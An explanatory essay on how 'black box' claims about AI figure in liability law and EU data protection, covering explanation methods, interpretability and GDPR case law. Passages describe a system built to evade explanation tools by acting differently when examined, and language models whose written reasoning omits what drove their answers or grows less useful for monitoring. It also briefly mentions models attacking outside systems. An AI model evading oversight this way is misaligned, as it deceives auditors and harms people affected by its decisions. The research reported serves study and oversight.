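# How "black box" claims about AI work in liability and regulation

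## What a "black box" claim says and where the law meets it

People call an AI system a black box when they can see what goes into it and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. The phrase turns up in disputes like that of CK, an Austrian customer. A mobile phone operator refused her a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the firm had reached it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian court found the firm had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not.

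A firm that says it "could not" explain a score may have a readable formula that it wants to keep from competitors, use a model that its own engineers cannot explain, or have deleted the data behind the score. The customer learns equally little in each case, but a different legal rule applies to the firm.

A black box claim asserts that nobody can know, explain or foresee the workings of an AI system, and is made to support a legal or policy conclusion. Developers (organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them on other people) make such claims to avoid blame or withhold material. The people the systems are used on also make them, usually to ask for an easier path to compensation, and regulators make them to justify duties to explain and rights to inspect.

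### Five statements in one phrase

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, uses both "black box" and "opacity" to mean the difficulty, even for experts and developers, of knowing why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is fitted to data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. This is a sensible technical use of the terms, but in legal argument "black box" can mean at least five different claims, any one of which can be true while the others are false.

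A "black box" claim can mean that a system is secret or that it is inscrutable. A system is secret when its owner could show the method, the data or the records but chooses not to. It is inscrutable when even experts with full access cannot state its reasoning in terms people can follow. Outsiders easily mistake one for the other because they need access to tell which it is, and the owner controls access. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls the two "different in law but similar in effect" because in both cases the people a decision affects get no reasons they can weigh.

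In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code, even when it is available), and the scale and complexity of the systems themselves. Most later writers start from her division. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, draws on the same distinctions to describe a tool that courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit further crimes. The tool is a black box because its owner keeps it secret; going by its documentation, it is not especially complex.

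The five statements leave out technical illiteracy because courts have long had a remedy for it. Chesterman, who divides the field in much the same way in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, observes that court orders can deal with proprietary systems, and expert witnesses with systems that only specialists understand. He thinks the new difficulty lies with "naturally" opaque systems, for which an expert may have no ordinary explanation to give. He sees three possibilities for these systems: finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, or refusing to let machines make certain decisions at all.

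"Nobody could predict it" concerns the time before an event, whereas an explanation comes after it. In one match, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that baffled expert observers, who thought it unwise until its purpose became clear later in the game. Chesterman notes that the program's programmers still could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies. Conversely, a lender's staff might know from long experience that a model always turns down a certain sort of applicant and still have no idea why.

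"Nobody told it to do that" is a statement about autonomy, a system's capacity to pursue an objective with little or no human input. It is nearly always true of a machine learning system in a weak sense, because developers supply data and a goal and do not write out each response. But a court still has to decide which person or company, if any, is legally responsible for what the system did. Nobody can sue or prosecute the system itself because, as the Law Commission points out, AI systems have no legal personality.

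The last statement is "nobody kept a record". People often mistake this for inscrutability, though it has nothing to do with how complicated a model is. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a barristers' commentary on English law, notes that uncertainty about causes can come either from the opacity of AI or from material that someone destroyed, tampered with or never gathered. In an awkward intermediate case, a record exists but a supplier holds it. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it would need.

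Some systems called black boxes fit none of the five. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, reviewed recent, highly cited research on AI in government and found that 31% of the papers motivated their work with one kind of system and then studied another. A paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a benefits calculator whose rules anyone with access could read. They also warn against assuming that rule-based systems are always easy to understand, since thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways a person can't follow. Calling a system AI therefore does not establish that it is inscrutable, which is a question of fact about that particular system.

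### Black boxes that engineers build on purpose

Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, a law professor and two computer scientists, argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024) that lawyers have spent too much time on how opaque the box is and too little on who built it. Engineers make black boxes deliberately through abstraction, which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, one program might square a whole number by multiplying it by itself, while another drops any minus sign and uses repeated addition. A programmer gets the same answer from either and doesn't need to look inside. Without abstraction, nobody could build large software.

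The boundary of the box also divides responsibility. Selbst and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee maker. If the machine takes whole beans, the manufacturer is responsible for a bad grind; if it takes ground coffee, the user is. If the instructions call for filtered water, a user who pours in tap water can't blame the manufacturer for the taste. If the instructions just say water, she can. Many boundaries are defensible, and engineers and product managers choose among them for efficiency, for profit or to reuse the component elsewhere, seldom with liability in mind.

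The same choice can decide a lawsuit. Selbst and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses image software to look for cancer. The developer trained the software on evenly lit pictures, but the doctor's picture has a bright light in it, so the software misses the tumour and the patient dies. If the developer had specified "uniformly lit images" as the input, the lighting would seem to be the doctor's responsibility. If the specification said only "images", the doctor could argue that she had no way of knowing that lighting mattered. The model and the mistake are the same in both cases, so a court that takes the specification as given lets the developer's engineers or sales department decide who was careless. Selbst and colleagues do not insist that the result must change, but they want the court to reach it by legal reasoning, for example by asking whether hospitals could take better pictures more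 cheaply than developers could allow for every kind of light.

To explain why a court would take the boundary as given, the article borrows a second sense of "black box" from the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom "blackboxing" is the way technical work disappears from view once it succeeds. People now speak of "facial recognition" as one technology with many uses. Its designers could instead have drawn the boundaries around admission to amusement parks, identity checks at banks and border control, and people would then think of three technologies, each with its own tests. Over time, people forget that the designers made a choice, judges and jurors included, and many lawyers also dislike technical detail. The article's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited the weight that judges could give to a secret risk score but did not examine how the tool worked.

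The article also describes a "black-box defense" in discrimination cases. Under American law, an employer may be liable for a hiring method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The employer can reply that the method serves a business need, and the rejected candidates can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative was available. The obvious alternative to a biased model is the same model with the bias reduced. But if everyone treats the model as a finished product that the employer bought and could not alter, the candidates can't rely on that alternative and have to find a rival product that works as well. Selbst and colleagues list several reasons for rejecting this defense, but concede that many employers could not build or retrain a model themselves, which is at least some reason to take it seriously.

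Much of this argument rests on invented cases, and it includes too few real ones to show how often courts accept a designer's boundary without noticing. The article does establish that courts can examine a product's inner workings when the law requires it. In American product cases they ask whether the maker had a reasonable alternative design, and in software copyright cases they analyse programs layer by layer. Courts outside America have also refused convenient boundaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. One of Google's defences was that users can check the summaries themselves, which would have put the checking outside the product. The court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

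### The legal ideas a claim runs into

The party with the burden of proof must convince the court of a fact, and loses if the fact stays unproved. In an English civil case, the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Much of the dispute over black boxes is about this burden, because it usually falls on the injured person, who then loses if nobody can find out what happened.

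Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that harm of this kind was reasonably foreseeable. A black box claim can complicate more than one of these steps. The Law Commission notes that the "but for" step may be hard to prove if nobody knows why a system produced its output. It adds that defendants might also argue that an unpredicted output was unforeseeable, or that it was an outside event that broke the causal chain between their conduct and the harm.

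Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product, however careful it was. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the claimant must still prove that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that this defect caused her damage.

A claimant needs evidence to prove her case, and the other side usually has it. A court can order that side to hand it over, a process called disclosure, or discovery in the United States. Companies often resist by pointing to trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it and that the owner takes steps to protect. A judge can still let the claimant's experts see the material on condition that they keep it confidential.

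Disclosure remedies secrecy, but it may do little about inscrutability. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who worked at the European Commission's research centre, tested this on imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed the best case for the victim, in which a cooperative defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs, and concluded that an expert would still struggle to prove fault or defect. The cases show that a claimant can get all the disclosure she asks for and still fail to prove her case. They were chosen to bring out such difficulties, so they are weak evidence of how common these accidents would be.

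The table sets each statement beside the party who usually makes it and the question a court then has to decide.

| Statement | Who usually makes it | Legal question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not show it" (secrecy) | Developers and deployers who face a request for reasons or evidence | Does the trade secret outweigh the other side's need to see the material? |
| "Nobody can explain it" (inscrutability) | Deployers who owe someone reasons; claimants who cannot trace a fault | What counts as an adequate explanation? Who bears the burden of proving defect and cause? |
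| "Nobody could predict it" (unpredictability) | Developers and deployers in negligence cases | Was harm of this kind reasonably foreseeable? |
| "Nobody told it to do that" (autonomy) | Deployers whose system misled or injured someone | Does the output count as the company's own act, or did it break the chain of causation? |
| "Nobody kept a record" | Deployers who cannot reconstruct a decision; claimants who blame them for it | Did someone have a duty to keep the record, and what may the court infer from its absence? |

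### The same claim from the other side

Claimants have used these statements at least as much as defendants have. An expert group that the European Commission set up on liability and new technologies wrote that tracing how an AI system's inputs led to its outputs may be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". Fernández Llorca and colleagues quote the group and conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. One way to do this is a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. European legislators have since written such presumptions into product liability law. A manufacturer could cite the same difficulty to argue that the victim has proved nothing.

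Unpredictability can likewise support either side's case. A defendant can argue that no reasonable person would have anticipated the harm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points to the opposite inference, that if users can foresee that an unpredictable system is apt to do something dangerous, using it may itself be negligent. Missing evidence can also count against the party who caused the gap. Deka Chambers cites a 2010 English Court of Appeal decision, *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, for the principle that when a defendant's breach of duty has made the claimant's case hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

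Regulators and their academic allies use the claim more broadly, to argue for openness before anyone is harmed. Abiri argues that opacity undermines the legitimacy of a decision, however accurate the system is. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) describes the metaphor as both a diagnosis (we do not know how the system works) and a political complaint (opacity blocks public scrutiny). The complaint is strongest when the system is secret, because its owner can disclose how it works. If the system is inscrutable, disclosure may not make it understandable, and the argument then has to be about whether anyone should use it for the purpose in question.

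People disagree about how much of this needs new law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But the taskforce also accepted that gaps in liability may emerge where autonomous systems make the decisions and nobody can prove causation, the Law Gazette reported.

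These statements can hurt either side's own case because they tend to imply more than the speaker wants. A company that tells a court that nobody could have known what its system would do has to reconcile that with what it told customers about testing. A claimant who insists that no expert could ever find the fault concedes that she cannot prove the defect directly, so she needs a legal presumption to rely on.

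## What can be found out about a model nobody fully understands

A lender whose engineers cannot explain their own model can still find out a lot about it. They can check what data they trained it on, which version was running on the day of a decision and what the applicant's file contained. They can also look up how often the model was wrong in tests and whether it did worse for some groups than for others. They can do all this only if someone kept the records.

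The engineers can also rerun the model with one detail changed. If a refused application succeeds when only the postcode is different, the postcode mattered to that refusal, even if nobody knows how the model used it. Larger tests work the same way. In the imagined case of the cancer software that missed a tumour, a developer who tried it on a few hundred brightly lit pictures would have found the weakness without knowing its cause. A rerun requires the same version of the model with the same settings, and the supplier may have replaced both. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the tester also needs many runs to tell whether a change made the difference.

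This kind of evidence is more useful in law than one might expect. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when American law requires people to explain their decisions, and finds that the purpose is usually to learn whether some factor affected the outcome. According to the paper, a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A company can often answer all three by rerunning the system. The paper therefore concludes that AI systems can generally meet the standard already applied to people, though this sometimes takes considerable effort. That conclusion is safest for systems with a short list of named inputs. When a language model (a system that produces text, such as a chatbot) is given a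 twenty-page file, what counts as one factor is much less clear.

### What would have changed the decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a simple kind, the counterfactual explanation, for people who face automated decisions. It gives the values that certain inputs had, and other values that would have produced a different score with everything else unchanged. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved her at £45,000.

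There are usually many such changes, and the ideal one is as small as possible. A program can search for it by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, x′ an altered one, f(x′) the model's score for the altered one and y′ the score the applicant needed. The term d(x, x′) measures how far apart the two applications are. The weight λ sets how much it matters to miss the target score, and the program raises it until the miss is small enough. Nobody has to describe the model's inner logic at any stage.

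Someone has to choose the distance d, and there is no neutral way to weigh £15,000 of income against three more years in the same job. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and say the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since an applicant may be unable to make it. They suggest giving her several different counterfactuals. They would also allow a counterfactual to combine changes, such as a new income and the new career that would bring it about.

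A counterfactual describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because he is a Capricorn. The star sign is a silly reason, but it explains the trust in the sense that the trust would vanish without it. A counterfactual can similarly reveal a bad reason for a decision. However, if either a different postcode or a higher income would have won approval, a lender can truthfully tell the applicant about only the income.

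### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many explanation tools try to measure how much each input contributed to a model's output. A common approach uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. The method treats the inputs as the players. It starts from a reference set of values that stands for "no particular information" and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Because an input's effect can depend on the order of switching, the method averages that effect over every order.

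With two inputs there are only two orders. Write v(income) for the score with her income and the reference's debt, v(debt) for the score with her debt and the reference's income, v(both) for her actual score and v(neither) for the reference's score. Then

income's contribution = ½[v(income) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(debt)]

debt's contribution = ½[v(debt) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(income)]

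The two contributions always add up to the gap between her score and the reference's.

Suppose an applicant scores 42 and the cutoff is 50. The lender could compare her with reference A, who barely qualifies, or with reference B, who qualifies comfortably.

| | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Both values from the reference | 50 | 70 |
| Her income, reference's debt | 60 | 55 |
| Reference's income, her debt | 40 | 60 |
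| Both values her own | 42 | 42 |
| Contribution of income | +6 | −16.5 |
| Contribution of debt | −14 | −11.5 |

Against A, income contributes +6, which is half of (60 − 50) plus half of (42 − 40). Debt contributes −14, which is half of (40 − 50) plus half of (42 − 60). A letter to the applicant would say that she was turned down because of her debt and that her income helped. Against B, the same arithmetic gives −16.5 for income and −11.5 for debt, so the letter would give her income as the main reason.

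Both calculations are correct and use the same model, but one explains why she scored 42 when A scored 50, and the other explains why she scored 42 when B scored 70. An applicant who receives only the main reason can't tell which comparison the lender made. She may also draw the wrong conclusion about what to change. B's debt (a score of 55), B's income (60) or A's debt (60) would each have been enough for approval on its own. If she can pay off a loan more easily than she can get a raise, the letter that gives her income as the main reason leads her to attempt the harder change.

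This is harder with real models. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Many combinations also describe implausible people, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and a model's score for such a person may mean very little.

### When explanations disagree or deceive

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting accounts of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six popular methods to the same models and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and whether each pushed the result up or down. The researchers also interviewed data scientists, most of whom had run into such conflicts at work. They had no principled way to settle them and tended to rely on a favourite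 method or their own intuition.

A dishonest developer can exploit the way explanation methods work. Two of the best-known tools are SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the altered copies tend to look different from real data, so a developer can train a second model to recognise them. The researchers built a system that used a discriminatory rule for real people and a harmless one for the copies. In one test on records of criminal defendants, the system's decisions about real people depended only on race, but the tools mostly attributed them to features that had played no part.

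This was a deliberate trick in a laboratory, and it does not prove that any company has tried it. A company hardly needs to, since it can change the main reason in an explanation just by choosing another reference. Anyone who relies on a post-hoc explanation in a dispute should ask which method and reference produced it, and whether someone independent has rerun the model. Rerunning it requires more access than a customer with only a letter has, though an auditor may have enough.

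### Written reasoning from language models

Many current language models are "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer that the user sees. If that text were a faithful record of what drove the answer, a deployer could save it and produce it when someone complained.

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what caused its answer, researchers plant a cause they already know about. They give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the answer switches to C when the hint is included, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a well-known test of this kind in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), it covered models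 including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning mentioned some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a larger test of twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, covering 10,506 cases in which the hint had swayed the answer. In 55.4% of them the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the answers could therefore have learned of the hint's influence in about a third of the cases, so a deployer who saves the answers but discards the reasoning loses most of the useful evidence. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, which can count a mention of the hint even when the text doesn't attribute the answer to it, and can miss mentions that use other words.

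Other researchers have altered the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the chain of thought short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after half the steps are removed, those steps probably did not produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews further work in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

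One comparison, however, found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though *Lie to Me* notes that the comparison used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites studies showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without any working, so the hint tests may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is on hard problems.

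Newer models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A chain of thought is still worth saving as evidence, but courts should treat it roughly as they would a witness's account of his own motives. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons after the fact.

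### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computation. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into another number. Anyone with the model can look up all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could have explained every number in it, whereas engineers who train a language model cannot do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote that page, campaign for a halt to advanced AI development.

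Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of a small Llama model, and used another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the Llama model to compare the two numbers, some of the most active parts were associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers then suppressed those parts, and the model gave the right answer.

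This is stronger evidence than any explanation in the previous sections, because the researchers found a suspected cause inside the model, removed it and saw the output change. An expert witness could defend such a finding. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses interpretability to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, where it is important to know what drove the model's decisions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

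Showing that something is absent from a model is far harder than showing that it is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives three reasons. A mechanism that accounts for a model's behaviour on the test examples may have a backup that takes over when researchers remove it. Researchers also often study a simpler stand-in trained to imitate the model's internal activity, and the stand-in may reach the same results by a different route. Finally, a tool can fail without any sign that it has failed. The survey therefore recommends that researchers state how much of the model they examined and with what tools. They can support the claim "We found no mechanism for deception in the tenth of the connections that we checked", but not "This model has no mechanism for deception".

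Even careful positive findings can be incomplete. The survey describes how one team worked out the method that small networks had learned for a problem in group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third later showed that both accounts were incomplete. These were tiny research networks, and commercial language models are far larger.

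Researchers disagree about how much of a large model anyone understands. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. For years, the standard evidence against this was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars, as though the network packed unrelated ideas together at random. Cammarata thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, found that neurons in language models are only sparsely active, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they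 will fire.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Some of the gap between that figure and Cammarata's "most neurons" may come from what each side counts as understanding. Someone could name every part of a model and still not know why it failed, which is what a court would want to know.

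Two of the largest research teams have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of the mechanism to finding uses that could produce results within about eighteen months. This does not suggest that interpretability has failed, but a party that promises a court a complete account of a large model's reasoning promises more than these teams now attempt.

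### Does accuracy require opacity?

Developers sometimes defend an opaque model by arguing that a readable one would make more mistakes. Many writers assume this trade-off exists. For example, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) mentions it in passing as one factor in choosing an explanation method for a case.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many of the decisions that end up in court don't need a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she says that when data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as income, age or past convictions, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and number of previous offences, which predicted rearrest in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret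 risk score in the *Loomis* case. She also thinks post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a readable model, and the developer could use that instead. In her view, opaque models persist partly because companies find it hard to charge for such simple rules.

Rudin's argument depends heavily on the kind of data. Photographs, speech and ordinary text are made up of pixels, sounds and words that mean little one at a time, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. Researchers train networks that are easier to read, and Barez and colleagues survey several designs, but none has replaced the opaque models in commercial use. The defence that nobody can explain a model is therefore plausible for a chatbot but rather weak for a credit score. A lender that offers this defence should expect to hear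 that it could have used a different model, and only a comparison on the lender's own data would show whether that is true.

### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

Lawmakers have also heard the opposite claim. *Lies and deception*, by Lovely and a co-author, recounts that in November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden in an open letter that the black box problem was solved. The firm made the same claim to a House of Lords committee that was looking into large language models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reproduces the sentence in full. In it, the firm concedes that people who want safety rules often bring up the black box, then asserts that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this secures the integrity of open-source models.

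In its written evidence on large language models, Andreessen Horowitz argued for open-source AI, in which developers publish their models for anyone to use, and warned against overbearing regulation. The claim that researchers could already see how these models reason supported its case because, if true, it would remove one of the arguments for regulating them. Publishing a model lets outsiders inspect its numbers, but they still understand those numbers no better than the developer does.

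Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. It is still false. Even Cammarata's essay, the most optimistic account of 2026, offers only a hypothesis. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had told a US Senate forum the same thing and later admitted it was wrong. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen prominent people who signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares could discover, nobody involved has corrected the record with either government.

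## Explaining automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people and places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A bank that scores its own applicants is a controller, and so is a credit agency that calculates scores and sells them to banks.

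Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

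Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many decisions that involve AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The article does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp that recommendation.

A controller has to inform people when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it gets their data from someone else (Article 14) and when they ask (Article 15). If it makes decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, all three articles require it to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing.

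Recital 71 lists, among other safeguards, a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but none of these articles uses the word "explanation" in connection with a decision. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law in which the legislators set out their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

### The argument over a right to explanation

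In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then both at Oxford, told machine learning researchers that the new law would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. That requirement would be hard to meet for anyone using a neural network to make decisions about people.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. A controller gives notice under Article 13 before it makes a decision, so the notice can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they read it the same way. The drafting history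 also supported their reading, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final law mentioned it only in a recital. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed".

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person receiving it, who needs it to exercise her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows its full logic and her own data can work out why it made its decision.

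Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, also in 2017, were more interested in whether the right would do any good than in whether it existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time or expertise to do much with an explanation, and a right that depends on individual complaints leaves the system unchanged. They put more hope in duties that apply while an organisation is building a system, such as impact assessments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits them with identifying a gap that no statute closes: an accurate list of what influenced a score is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. One example is the applicant whose letter gives income as the main reason, when paying off a loan would have been enough.

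Wachter and her co-authors argued more convincingly from the law's drafting history, and Selbst and Powles from its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on what EU law means, gives a lot of weight to purpose.

### When a score is already a decision

The first case to reach that court was about who makes the decision. A bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

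The CJEU ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position because it would have meant that nobody owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain, and the bank, which had made one, did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a controller has to comply with it even if the person never objects.

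National courts have to decide what counts as "strongly" from evidence about what people did with the score. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, and sent the case back for a lower court to determine how far employment advisers relied on the estimate. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined Uber's account of human review in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had closed. Uber said that employees had made the decisions, but the court found that their part in them had been little more than symbolic.

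These rulings make it harder for a deployer to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer. The article still doesn't apply if the employee regularly departs from the score and can show it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

CK, an Austrian customer who could not get a ten-euro-a-month phone contract, had won her case long before the CJEU heard it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to tell her about the logic involved in the automated decision. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more. It lost in October 2019, and that decision became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so, finding that the company had met its obligation even though it had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

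What the company had told her was odd. It said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. Yet the profile behind the refusal had judged her unable to pay ten euros a month. A Vienna court that had to decide what enforcement required appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what she should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
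- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

The CJEU's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settled most of the academic argument. It held that Article 15 gives the person affected "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached in her case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had said the text contained no such right. The judges' main reason, close to that of Selbst and Powles, was that someone who does not understand why a company decided against her cannot properly contest the decision.

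The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The judges arrived at this phrase by comparing the law's language versions, since EU laws are equally valid in every official language. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. "Meaningful" is "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian and closer to "important" in the Polish. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be intelligible as well as useful and important.

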